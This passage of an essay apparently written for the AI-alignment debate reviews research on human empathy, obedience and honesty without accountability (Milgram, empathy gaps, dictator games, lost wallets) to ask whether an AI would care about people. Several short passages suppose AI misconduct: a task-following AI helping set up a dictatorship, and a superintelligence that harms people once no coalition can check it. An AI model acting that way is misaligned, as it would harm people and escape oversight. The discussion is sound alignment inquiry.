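Psychopaths could still have done a large share of the killing in Rwanda. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they would have caused only a quarter of the deaths, and some 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would have caused the rest. Those 20,000 would be under 2% of adult Hutu men, which is close to the rate of psychopathy in studies that used Hare's checklist. However, prisoners have good reason to understate what they did, and a man with grenades at a crowded church can kill many people whatever his personality. The main killers also needed the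 ordinary participants, who manned the roadblocks and searched the fields. Straus (2017) cautions that studying the lower ranks may not reveal much about how a genocide begins. Abnormal leaders may matter a lot even where most of their followers are normal.

### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran experiments in 1961 and 1962 in which he could change one detail at a time, which historians cannot do with Józefów. Each volunteer played a teacher and had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When the volunteer objected, an experimenter told him to continue.

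In Milgram's best-known experiment, nearly two thirds of volunteers went to 450 volts, but he ran more than 20 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them and found that 323 of 740 volunteers, or 43.6%, went to 450 volts. The rate varied widely between versions.

| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
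| Standard version, with the learner crying out in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The last row matters most to the dispute about caring. When people could choose the voltage, almost nobody chose the maximum, so the volunteers had no general wish to torture anyone. They cared enough about the learner to hold back when the choice was theirs, but most didn't care enough to stop when a man in a lab coat asked them to go on. The critics' second premise depends on there being perpetrators of this kind.

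This reading assumes that the volunteers believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) describes an archived, unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. According to PsyPost (2019), an earlier study of 91 recorded interviews found that most obedient volunteers justified themselves by saying that the learner was not really being harmed.

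However, these volunteers gave their answers afterwards, and someone who has apparently just tortured a stranger has a strong motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Researchers writing in Scientific American conclude that the evidence is strongly against such doubts being the reason people obeyed. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoids the problem by using real, mildly painful shocks. She reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed her, 21 of them for the victim's sake. But giving a mild shock is much easier to excuse than giving one of 450 volts.

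Jerry Burger repeated one version of Milgram's experiment in 2006 but stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protests. Of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point, 79% had continued to the end, and Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, used this figure to estimate what his own 70 volunteers would have done. Time's *Replicating Milgram* reports that 70% were willing to go on, compared with 83% in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Volunteers with more empathy were hardly less obedient, if at all, according to FORRT's teaching text *Obedience to Authority*. Watching one other person refuse made no difference either, although two refusals had made a large difference in Milgram's laboratory.

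So the behaviour seems to be real, even if Lönnqvist (*Manufacturing Pessimism*, 2026) is right that Milgram and the textbooks presented it to look as dark as possible. He notes, for instance, that Milgram's film of the experiments played down the people who resisted. Why people obeyed is much less clear.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject the usual explanation, blind obedience. (This Haslam is Alexander, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) Milgram's volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, and typically refused when he said that they had no choice. People who simply obeyed orders would have done the reverse. Haslam and Reicher think the volunteers identified with science and believed they were serving a good cause. They make the same argument about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport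 of Jews to the death camps and defied his superiors when he thought them too soft.

This explains the response to direct orders well, but it has done less well in later tests. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar measured how much volunteers identified with an experimenter who told them to give real shocks, and found that this had no effect on how often they refused. In *Please continue*, Kaposi (2021) listened to recordings of 140 of Milgram's sessions and heard almost no attempt to inspire the participants. The experimenter mostly said "Please continue", and it nearly always worked.

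A second study of the tapes fits even less well with the idea that people obeyed out of devotion to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of the fully obedient volunteers followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shocks, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made the test pointless. People who eventually quit had broken it in only 30.6%. Someone who cared about the research would presumably have wanted the learner to hear the question, though stress could explain the rule-breaking too.

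In interviews after the sessions, relatively few volunteers mentioned a commitment to science, and more said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher argue in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that this is compatible with their view. They may be right, but counting both commitment to science and trust in the experimenter as "followership" makes their theory rather hard to refute.

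### Violence as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argued in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the person who commits it feels that he ought to. He is trying to make a relationship what he thinks it should be, for example by protecting his group, enforcing respect for rank, or getting even. A father who beats a disobedient son may believe that a good father has to. A family that kills a daughter for "honour" may dread doing it and feel ashamed until it is done. Fiske and Rai described the perpetrators' morality without endorsing it.

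One problem with the theory is that people invent justifications afterwards, and these can sound just like duties they felt at the time. The claim about "most" violence may also be too strong, since it draws largely on ethnography and history, and much robbery seems to be about money. The theory is more convincing where violence also harms the perpetrator, as when a family continues a feud in which it keeps losing sons.

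The men at Józefów had little sense of a noble mission and were bitter about what they had to do. But *Ordinary Men* describes a humbler duty, which was to their comrades. The battalion was going to shoot the Jews in any case, so a man who stepped out left a horrible job to the others. Concern for the men next to them may have been part of what kept men in the firing squad. If so, more concern for other people would not necessarily have saved anyone in the village, because that concern would have had to extend to the villagers.

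### People who refused

Some people's care did extend to outsiders. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised about 28,000 people who risked their lives to save Jews. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 non-rescuers. The rescuers spoke more often of obligations to all human beings, and more often remembered their parents explaining things to them instead of hitting them. About two thirds had first helped because somebody asked. The interviews took place some forty years later, when the rescuers knew they were widely admired, which may have affected how they described their upbringing. Their reports of being asked are easier to believe, because they make the rescuers sound less heroic.

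Refusers in the laboratory also tended to put themselves in the victim's place. PsyPost reports that in an analysis of 117 of Milgram's recordings, people who defied the experimenter often appealed to the Golden Rule or said the learner should decide. The lieutenant who refused to take part at Józefów gave practical reasons, such as his prosperous business, but he was also the only one to mention that he had known many Jews.

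The rescuers are a second existence proof for the hopeful side. They show that a person can learn to care about strangers so firmly that propaganda, neighbours and the threat of death do not stop it. Their caring was dependable under danger, but they had little power over anyone, so their example doesn't show how such people would behave if they had a great deal.

### False beliefs or selfishness?

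Alignment writers have argued about which of these causes matters most. In one online exchange, a commenter who had compared raising humans to training an AI argued that erroneous beliefs, not psychopathy, led to the genocide of Native Americans and the Atlantic slave trade. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, replied that neither explanation was enough. He thought psychopaths help start such movements, and most other participants then come to believe that the victims started the conflict or are not really human, because the belief lets them keep thinking well of themselves and avoid a dangerous quarrel with their peers. Others, he said, know that what is being done is wrong but go along because their families would suffer if they did not.

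Herd's answer fits the evidence better. American slavery is a good test because slaveholders did say that black people were incapable of learning. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out in an 1852 speech that Southern states had laws against teaching slaves to read. Those laws would have been unnecessary if slaves couldn't learn. Slaveholders officially held a false belief, but they evidently knew enough to act on the truth when their property was at stake.

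If cruelty comes from honest mistakes, a better-informed mind should be less cruel, and a superintelligence would be better informed than anybody. Even Goldhagen's theory allows some hope of this, since he thought Germans had largely given up their murderous antisemitism after the war. But if people believe whatever suits them, intelligence may only help them find better excuses. And if they only ever cared when it was easy or when their friends approved, new facts won't change that. Trapp, who wept over his orders and complained about them all day, already knew that the people of Józefów were human.

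The first commenter drew a more hopeful conclusion from Herd's point about peers. A language model might be hard to talk into genocide, because it has no comrades to call it a coward and no family to protect, and it has learned from a culture that treats genocide as the standard example of evil. The commenter worried more about an AI trained only to carry out tasks, which would follow any order that was not obviously unethical and could help someone set up a dictatorship.

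## How far does empathy weaken for outsiders, and can that be changed?

People who are devoted to their families and comrades can be callous towards strangers. A test of general empathy may therefore miss what matters in a conflict, so some psychologists measure empathy for each side separately.

### The empathy gap

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied how Americans felt about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees, and Greeks about Germans. They told the American participants that their team of English speakers would compete against a team of Arabic speakers at solving puzzles. Each participant first read about 16 recent events in the lives of people on the two teams, such as a serious illness, and rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. People scored high on empathy if good news pleased them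 and bad news upset them. Parochial empathy was a person's empathy score for Americans minus their score for Arabs.

The average gap was small. The 84 Americans who passed the attention checks scored 80.7 for Americans and 78.3 for Arabs. But the gap varied from person to person, and people with a wider gap solved fewer of the 20 optional puzzles that each earned ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent. Most participants also answered questions a week later. Those with a wider gap allotted Arabs a smaller share of US visas, and when they divided money between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen, they gave less to the victims of drone strikes.

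In all three countries, people who felt more for the outside group treated it better, and people who felt more for their own group treated the outside group worse. In the Hungarian and Greek studies, this held after the researchers controlled for general empathy. A warm-hearted person tends to feel a lot for both groups, and these feelings have opposite effects on how they treat outsiders, which may be why general empathy is a poor predictor of that treatment. Bruneau and colleagues had expected the people most willing to let outsiders suffer to be those who felt a lot for their own group and little for the other, unlike psychopaths, who feel little for either.

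The analysis in effect compares Hungarians who feel equally sorry for refugees, and finds that those who feel sorrier for other Hungarians help refugees less. This does not show that loving one's own people makes one cruel. The results are also correlations, so something else, such as nationalism, could cause both the gap in empathy and the reluctance to help.

### Favouritism or hostility?

In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled experiments on cooperation and found that people cooperate 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group. With a gap of that size, a person dealing with a fellow member would be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no favouritism.

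The gap was only 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where the other player can do nothing in return. It was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. It was also larger when both players knew which group the other belonged to. Much of the favouritism seems to come from expecting one's own group to return the favour. Expecting a return is different from caring, and an agent that needed nothing from anybody would not have that reason to cooperate.

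Balliet and his colleagues also concluded that people discriminate because they favour insiders, not because they want to hurt outsiders. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* describes experiments with groups that disagreed about right and wrong. Members of these groups favoured one another more strongly than members of other groups did, but showed no sign of being more hostile to the other side. This contradicts earlier evidence from real-life groups.

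Real rivals may sometimes go beyond withholding help and take pleasure in each other's pain. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* summarises a study in which Grit Hein and colleagues scanned sports fans' brains. When someone from their own side was in pain, the fans showed more activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to one's own pain and to other people's. When the person in pain was from a rival side, activity rose in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. As with the prisoners in Decety's study, this doesn't establish that anyone enjoyed seeing the pain. Larger experiments with football fans found no bias when people judged how painful something was without any context.

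### Do people see their enemies as less than human?

A popular explanation of hostility is that people stop seeing their enemies as human. *The ascent of man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) tested this by directly asking people how "evolved" various groups were, using the well-known picture in which an ape-like ancestor turns step by step into a modern human. Ratings ran from 0 for the ape-like figure to 100 for the modern human. According to Northwestern University's *How Americans See Muslims* (2015), 1,065 Americans rated Muslims about 12 to 15 points below Americans, and a smaller British sample rated them more than 20 points lower.

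Ratings of Arabs fell further in the days after the Boston Marathon bombing. Kteily and colleagues found that people who gave such low ratings were much more likely to support torture and violent retaliation. But Bruneau (2018) thinks people probably don't mean the ratings literally, and use the scale as a metaphor to say that some groups are superior to others. Someone can believe that foreigners are inferior without doubting that they are people.

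Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, raises the more basic objection that persecutors often credit their victims with human minds and hate them for their imagined plans. Propagandists who call their victims rats also accuse them of greed, plotting and treachery, which are human vices. The Nazis, for example, described Jews as vermin but also as the masterminds of a world conspiracy. Much cruelty also aims to humiliate people, which would be pointless if the victims couldn't feel shame.

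This is a strong objection to the idea that persecutors fail to notice other minds, but it doesn't undermine the finding that people who rate a group as less evolved are more willing to see it hurt. If cruelty came from overlooking minds, a machine that understood people perfectly would be unlikely to be cruel, but if Over is right, understanding people offers much less protection against cruelty.

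### Can people learn to empathise with outsiders?

The empathy gap can shrink after only a little experience. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), Hein, Engelmann and colleagues scanned the brains of young Swiss men who were watching other men receive painful shocks. At first, the participants' left anterior insula responded more strongly when the victim was Swiss than when he was of Balkan descent. People from the Balkans are a large minority in Switzerland and often face hostility.

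Each participant then expected 20 painful shocks himself. Before each one, another man could give up five Swiss francs to cancel it, and he did so 15 times. This helper had a Balkan name for half the participants and a Swiss name for the other half. Finally, everyone watched a new Swiss man and a new Balkan man receive shocks. Participants with a Balkan helper responded more strongly to the new Balkan man's pain than they had to the first Balkan man's. Participants with a Swiss helper showed no change in their response.

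Hein and colleagues explain this with a standard rule from learning theory. People learn from prediction errors, which measure how far an outcome differs from what they expected:

δ = α(λ − V)

V is what the participant expects from the helper, λ is the value of what the helper does, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much one event changes the expectation. The researchers set α at 0.3, scored help as 54 and refusal as 6, and based each man's starting V on his first impressions. Someone who starts at 24 gets a signal of 0.3 × (54 − 24) = 9 from the first act of help. His expectation rises to 33, so a second act gives him a signal of only 6.3. Someone who starts at 44 gets a signal of only 3 from the first act. A man therefore learns more from help he didn't expect, and he learns the most from the first few acts. In the experiment, the signals from the first one or two acts of help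 predicted how much each man's brain response would change, but those from the third and fourth did not.

The study had only 38 usable participants, all men, and it measured brain activity, not how anyone treated people from the Balkans. In a Radboud University press release that Neuroscience News republished, Jan Engelmann said the effect lasted at least 20 minutes. He thought people would probably need repeated good experiences to keep it from fading.

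Reading a few sentences about someone can also reduce the empathy gap. *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015) reports that people assigned to invented teams felt more empathy for their own team than for its competitors. The gap shrank when participants read short descriptions of the individuals, apparently because they paid less attention to team membership. Descriptions of what a person was thinking or feeling worked best.

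Empathy can also weaken through learning. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) showed women videos of people in pain, along with another person's supposed reactions. The women came to report more empathy after seeing strong reactions and less after seeing weak ones. Both changes carried over to victims they hadn't seen before. In the paper's brain-scanning study, women who had seen strong reactions were willing to give up 26 minutes to help a victim, compared with 21 before. Those who had seen weak reactions were as willing to help as before, despite reporting less empathy. Polish participants in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand* read long lists of hateful comments about Arabs, and afterwards showed weaker brain responses of the kind involved in understanding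 another person's pain.

There is much less evidence about how long any of this lasts. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* says it is unclear whether training people to take an outsider's perspective has lasting effects. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage found that, a year after a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, young people who had attended had more empathy for the other ethnic group than similar people who hadn't, and gave more money to help its poor children. Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers in Iraq to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Up to six months later, those who had played with Muslims were more likely to train with them, but were hardly friendlier to Muslim strangers off the pitch.

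So the empathy gap isn't fixed, which weakens the critics' third premise. An AI's trainers could presumably give it far more good experiences with people than a workshop can give its participants. But the same evidence suggests that one set of experiences may undo what a learner gained from another, which should worry anyone who needs an AI to care dependably.

### A reward that changes sign

Steven Byrnes, who expects AI to be ruthless by default, has proposed a mechanism that could produce much of this. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) suggests that a single inborn brain circuit underlies both compassion and spite. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether he sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about him.

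| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The left-hand column amounts roughly to a product:

reward ≈ s × a × w

Here *s* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, *a* is how important the person seems, and *w* is how well they seem to be doing, which is negative if they are suffering. A friend's pain is then unpleasant, an enemy's is pleasant, and the pain of someone who seems unimportant has little effect.

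The cooperation experiments suggest that the usual outsider has a low *a*, and that people neglect him without wishing him harm. A hated rival has a negative *s*. The model is also consistent with Over's objection, since people can enjoy an enemy's suffering only if they think he can suffer.

Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail. People may not think about the sufferer, may not see him as a person, may see him as an enemy, may consider him unimportant, or may wrongly believe he is doing fine. He also argues that sympathy gives people a motive to let these failures happen. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant, people feel better if they help him, but they also feel better if they look away or decide he brought it on himself. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to suffering. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, because people enjoy thinking of themselves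 as the sort of person others admire for being compassionate.

Nobody has yet confirmed this hypothesis about brain circuits. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose. A simple switch between friend and enemy can't easily produce both attitudes at once. Perhaps the switch flips back to friend when the soldier is lying on the ground, but if it can flip at any moment, the hypothesis could fit almost any behavior.

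Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward out of an AI. This is sensible, but it mainly deals with hostility. An AI could still ignore people or think them unimportant. And if their suffering registered as a punishment, the AI would have a motive to stop noticing it.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the concern that an AI with human-like drives could draw the wrong "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare it cares about. Humans seem to have inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and miss bacteria, while people disagree about bees. An AI with too narrow a circle might care about humans as little as humans care about bacteria, and one with too wide a circle might spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears that could have gone to people.

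### Animals

Both sides of the dispute cite how people treat the weaker beings they already share the world with. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many of these animals spend their lives in cramped sheds. One commenter in the alignment debate noted that science and capitalism hugely increased human cruelty to animals as people became more powerful, though they did not create it.

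The defenders cited people who give up meat for the animals' sake as a counterexample. One defender, a vegan who considered animals no less morally important than children, guessed that this view came from a parental instinct that had spread beyond children. The same instinct may explain why people call themselves the mothers of their cats. If this guess is right, inborn rewards that evolved for the care of children can lead people to value creatures that will never repay them, which is the kind of case required for the human existence proof.

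Vegans are a small minority, however, and most people who eat meat don't hate animals. Many are fond of them and object to cruelty, but still buy factory-farmed products. Some of the failures of sympathy Byrnes describes seem to contribute to this. Farms and slaughterhouses are out of sight, and the packaging often shows a contented cow.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people adjust their concern for animals to suit their diet. In 2010 Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general and thought a cow less deserving of moral concern. This was a single small experiment, but its results are what we would expect if people's concern weakens when it becomes inconvenient.

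The comparison with AI has a weakness, which is that hardly anyone brings children up to put chickens first. Most parents teach them to eat chicken. Developers who wanted an AI to care about humans would make humans the main object of its training. Byrnes would go further and tune the AI's detectors to people in particular, leaving it to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. (He thinks that people mostly do want this when it costs them nothing.)

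Pets are a closer comparison, because people live with them and learn to love them individually. A family may spend thousands on an operation for its dog and still eat pork, although pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs. Familiarity evidently matters more here than any principle about which minds deserve care. An AI that spent its whole training among people might likewise come to regard them as a family regards its dog. That would be far better for people than being treated as livestock, but owners also have their dogs neutered and decide when to put them down.

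## How do people behave when no one can punish them?

One alignment writer suspects that much apparent human kindness depends on victims being able to retaliate, tell others or call the police. Most people can do these things, but a dog cannot complain about its owner. The writer observed that anarchists who expect people to cooperate without a state usually rely on workers' councils or village opinion to keep everybody in line. The writer had grown up in a Unitarian church that taught children to do good for its own sake, and thought that even Unitarians behaved as if good conduct needed enforcing.

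### A stranger on an island

The writer proposed a thought experiment to separate kindness from fear of the consequences. A man shares a desert island with one other person, and there isn't much food. The stranger speaks no language the man knows, has a personality he can't relate to, cannot move, and has a skin disease so disfiguring that the man recoils from him. Nobody else knows the stranger exists, and nobody will ever learn what happened to him. Would a typical person keep him alive? The writer then asked readers who are sure they would help whether they would agree to be the helpless one, with a companion picked at random from the world's population.

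Like the man on the island, a superintelligence would not need people for anything and would have nothing to fear from them. The writer concluded that even if AIs were as easy to align as children, people would always have to keep them in check with the threat of a stronger coalition. No coalition of humans could count on being stronger than a superintelligence. The writer therefore wanted an AI that would treat people well in any circumstances, not one that would kill them as soon as they could no longer outwit it.

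The scenario changes several things at once, which makes it hard to interpret. A man who lets the stranger starve may do so because he is hungry, and he might have done the same in front of witnesses. One commenter replied that looking after humans might cost a superintelligence about as much as feeding a stray cat costs us, and that it might not find us disgusting. The writer agreed that it would more likely be neutral. The second question also proves less than it seems to. If nine people in ten would help, it would still be foolish to volunteer for the helpless role. (A one-in-ten chance of cruelty would be far too high for a superintelligence too, of course.)

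The writer saw no way to run such an experiment, but economists have run many milder ones, in which they can change one condition at a time.

### Sharing money in secret

The simplest of these is the dictator game, the money-sharing game that Mayer's violent offenders played. In 2011 Christoph Engel pooled the results of 129 papers on it. On average, dictators gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing and 17% gave exactly half.

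In most versions of the dictator game, the recipient never learns who the dictator was, but the experimenter often does. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues hid each student's choice from the experimenter too. Each student took an unmarked envelope containing ten $1 bills behind a screen, kept as many as they liked, and replaced them with slips of blank paper so that every envelope felt the same. A few envelopes had contained only paper from the start, so the experimenter couldn't conclude from an envelope without money that a student had kept everything. Nearly two thirds of the students kept all $10, and fewer than one in ten gave $4 or more.

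This design removes accountability about as completely as a laboratory can, yet a minority of dictators still gave money. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, went further by using recipients who did not know they were in an experiment or where the money came from. They concluded that the dictators who still gave were acting largely from inner motives.

Other experiments suggest that many people give because the game makes giving seem expected. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5 that he could share. In other versions, the dictator could also take some of the recipient's money. The subjects were University of Maryland students, and each played only one version.

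| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average result for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | lost $1.00 |

If the students had cared only about how much money the recipient ended up with, those who gave $1 in the first version should have given $1 in the second, since they still could. List suggests that people work out what is expected of them from the choices on offer. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous choice, but fairly decent when they could have taken money from the other player.

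The last version is more encouraging because two thirds of the students neither gave nor took money when the recipient had spent half an hour sorting mail for his $5. They could have taken all of it without him finding out who they were, although List does not describe hiding their choices from the experimenters. Accountability was low in all four versions, but behaviour changed depending on whether taking the money felt like theft.

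Engel had found that the option to take the other person's money made no significant difference across studies. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his analysis in 2014 and found that he had coded this option wrongly and that its effect was substantial. The effect seems to depend on who receives the money. In a later experiment, the option to take made people much less generous to an anonymous partner, but they stayed generous when the partner was a charity.

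### Excuses

A person who wants to think of himself as fair can also avoid finding out that he is being unfair. Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* with a dictator game that had two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1. Option B paid them $5 each. The dictator could give up $1 to make the recipient $4 better off, and 74% did.

In a second version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin toss had decided whether the recipient's payments stayed the same or were swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% of dictators did not click, and 86% of those chose A, which had an even chance of leaving the recipient with $1.

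The first version had only 19 dictators and the second had 32, but the result has held up fairly well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, in which the researchers could not link choices to people. *Ignorance by choice* (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided learning how their choice would affect someone else. The option to stay ignorant lowered the rate of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. The size of the effect depends on the experiment's design. In a close replication of the original by Lind and colleagues, 78% of dictators chose to find out, and selfish choices were not significantly more common than when everyone knew the payments.

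Spiekermann suggests that some people who stay ignorant aren't hypocrites, because they sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know that somebody will otherwise lose out. This would explain why they choose A after not looking, but not why they don't look. A person who cared about the recipient would want to know, since they could find out without giving anything up.

Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version of the game, in which two dictators share responsibility for the outcome. The recipient gets only $1 if both dictators choose the selfish option, and otherwise all three players get $5. Each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly than one deciding alone.

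This is odd, because Alice's choice matters only if Bob has chosen selfishly. In that case she can still give up $1 to make Cindy $4 better off, just as she could alone, though Bob also loses $1. But if she chooses selfishly too, she can now tell herself that the outcome was not only her doing.

Excuses can also change what people think is fair. James Konow had students stuff envelopes and paid some of them more per envelope for no reason. The better-paid students then divided the joint earnings between themselves and a partner who had done the same amount of work, and kept 59% on average. Afterwards, when they divided money between two strangers in the same situation and had nothing to gain, many gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. Students who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers. Some of the better-paid students had apparently come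 to believe their own excuse, that a higher rate justified a larger share. Caring is less dependable if people can change their standards in this way, because they can then go on behaving badly with a clear conscience.

These manipulations reduced the shame of being selfish, whether in front of others or in private, and that was enough to change what many people did. They didn't make punishment less likely, since hardly anyone in the games faced it anyway.

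### Lying about dice

Lying in secret is easier to study, because researchers can estimate how much a group lies without catching anybody. In a standard design, participants roll a die in private and report the number. In the version Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, the researchers never saw the dice, and participants who reported a number from one to five earned that many Swiss francs, while those who reported a six earned nothing.

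About 6.4% of participants reported a six, though about 16.7% must have rolled one. Nobody had a reason to claim a six falsely, so the people who reported one were presumably honest. Since honest people roll a six one time in six, multiplying by six gives an estimate that 39% of participants were honest. Five, the most profitable number, made up 35% of reports. Subtracting the people who really rolled a five leaves roughly a fifth of participants who told the biggest lie they could. Reports of four were also too common, at 27%, so some people evidently lied for less than the full amount, perhaps because a four looked more believable.

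Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies in 2019, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They measured lying as the share of the possible gain that people took:

share taken = (average payment − honest average) / (maximum payment − honest average)

On average, participants took a little under a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying. For example, if a die roll pays £1 to £6, honest reports would earn £3.50 on average, and everyone would earn £6 if they all lied to get the most money. Participants who took a little under a quarter of that £2.50 difference would earn about £4.10 on average.

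Abeler and his colleagues then ran new experiments to find out why. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive can affect people even in die-rolling experiments, where nobody can prove or punish lying, because an experimenter who hears a high number may still suspect a lie.

Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy found that this small risk of exposure matters. In their standard version, raising the reward to as much as $50 did not make people lie more. In another version, participants thought of a number, rolled a die and said whether the two matched, so nobody else could ever know what number they had thought of. More people lied in this version, and lying increased with the reward. This is among the most worrying results for anyone who hopes a superintelligence would stay honest, because higher rewards increased lying only when exposure was impossible.

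### Lost wallets

Most of these experiments used students, who knew researchers were studying them. *Civic honesty around the globe*, by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, tested people who did not know they were in a study. Research assistants walked into banks, theatres, hotels, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. They handed a wallet to someone at the counter, said they had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. The wallet was transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with an email address. Some wallets also held money, usually worth about $13. The researchers did this more than 17,000 times and counted how many people contacted the owner.

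People contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, and the rate rose in 38 of the 40 countries, according to the University of Michigan. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94. There, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Academic economists and the public had both expected people to return wallets less often when they held more money, the University of Zurich reports.

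The researchers think that keeping an empty wallet feels like not bothering to return it, but keeping one with money in it feels like stealing, and most people don't want to think of themselves as thieves. They also found some concern for the owner. In the three countries with the larger sum, people were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useful only to the owner.

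The experiment lowered accountability without removing it. The person at the counter had taken the wallet from someone who might come back, and colleagues may have been watching. But witnesses and security cameras made no difference to the results, according to Scientific American, so fear of being caught probably wasn't the main reason people were honest. The study didn't test what passers-by do with wallets they find themselves.

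The wallet experiment may also have counted some honest people as dishonest. When other researchers repeated it in China in 2023, only about a quarter of recipients emailed the owner, but more than three quarters kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied the parking tickets of diplomats at the United Nations in New York. The diplomats had immunity, so the city couldn't make them pay. Between 1997 and 2002 they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

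Kuwait's diplomats in New York averaged almost 250 unpaid parking tickets each per year, and those from Egypt and Chad averaged more than 100. Diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had essentially none. In general, the more corrupt a country was by standard measures, the more tickets its diplomats left unpaid. Late in 2002 the city gained the power to take away diplomats' special number plates, and the US government could deduct unpaid fines from a country's foreign aid. Unpaid tickets then fell by about 98%.

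Fisman and Miguel read the differences between countries as evidence that people take the norms they learned at home with them. The Norwegians are a good example for the hopeful side, because they kept obeying a rule for years after moving to a place where they could ignore it. But the Kuwaitis, who often broke the rule, were presumably also following norms they had learned at home.

Diplomats with immunity were still accountable in some ways. The tickets identified each diplomat's country, newspapers wrote about the worst offenders, and a government could discipline its own staff. Norway's diplomats may have committed fewer offences than Kuwait's simply because their government was more likely to discipline them. The fall in offences after 2002 is easier to interpret, because the same countries were still sending diplomats to the same crowded city, and most of the offences stopped as soon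 as they carried a penalty.

### How far this evidence goes

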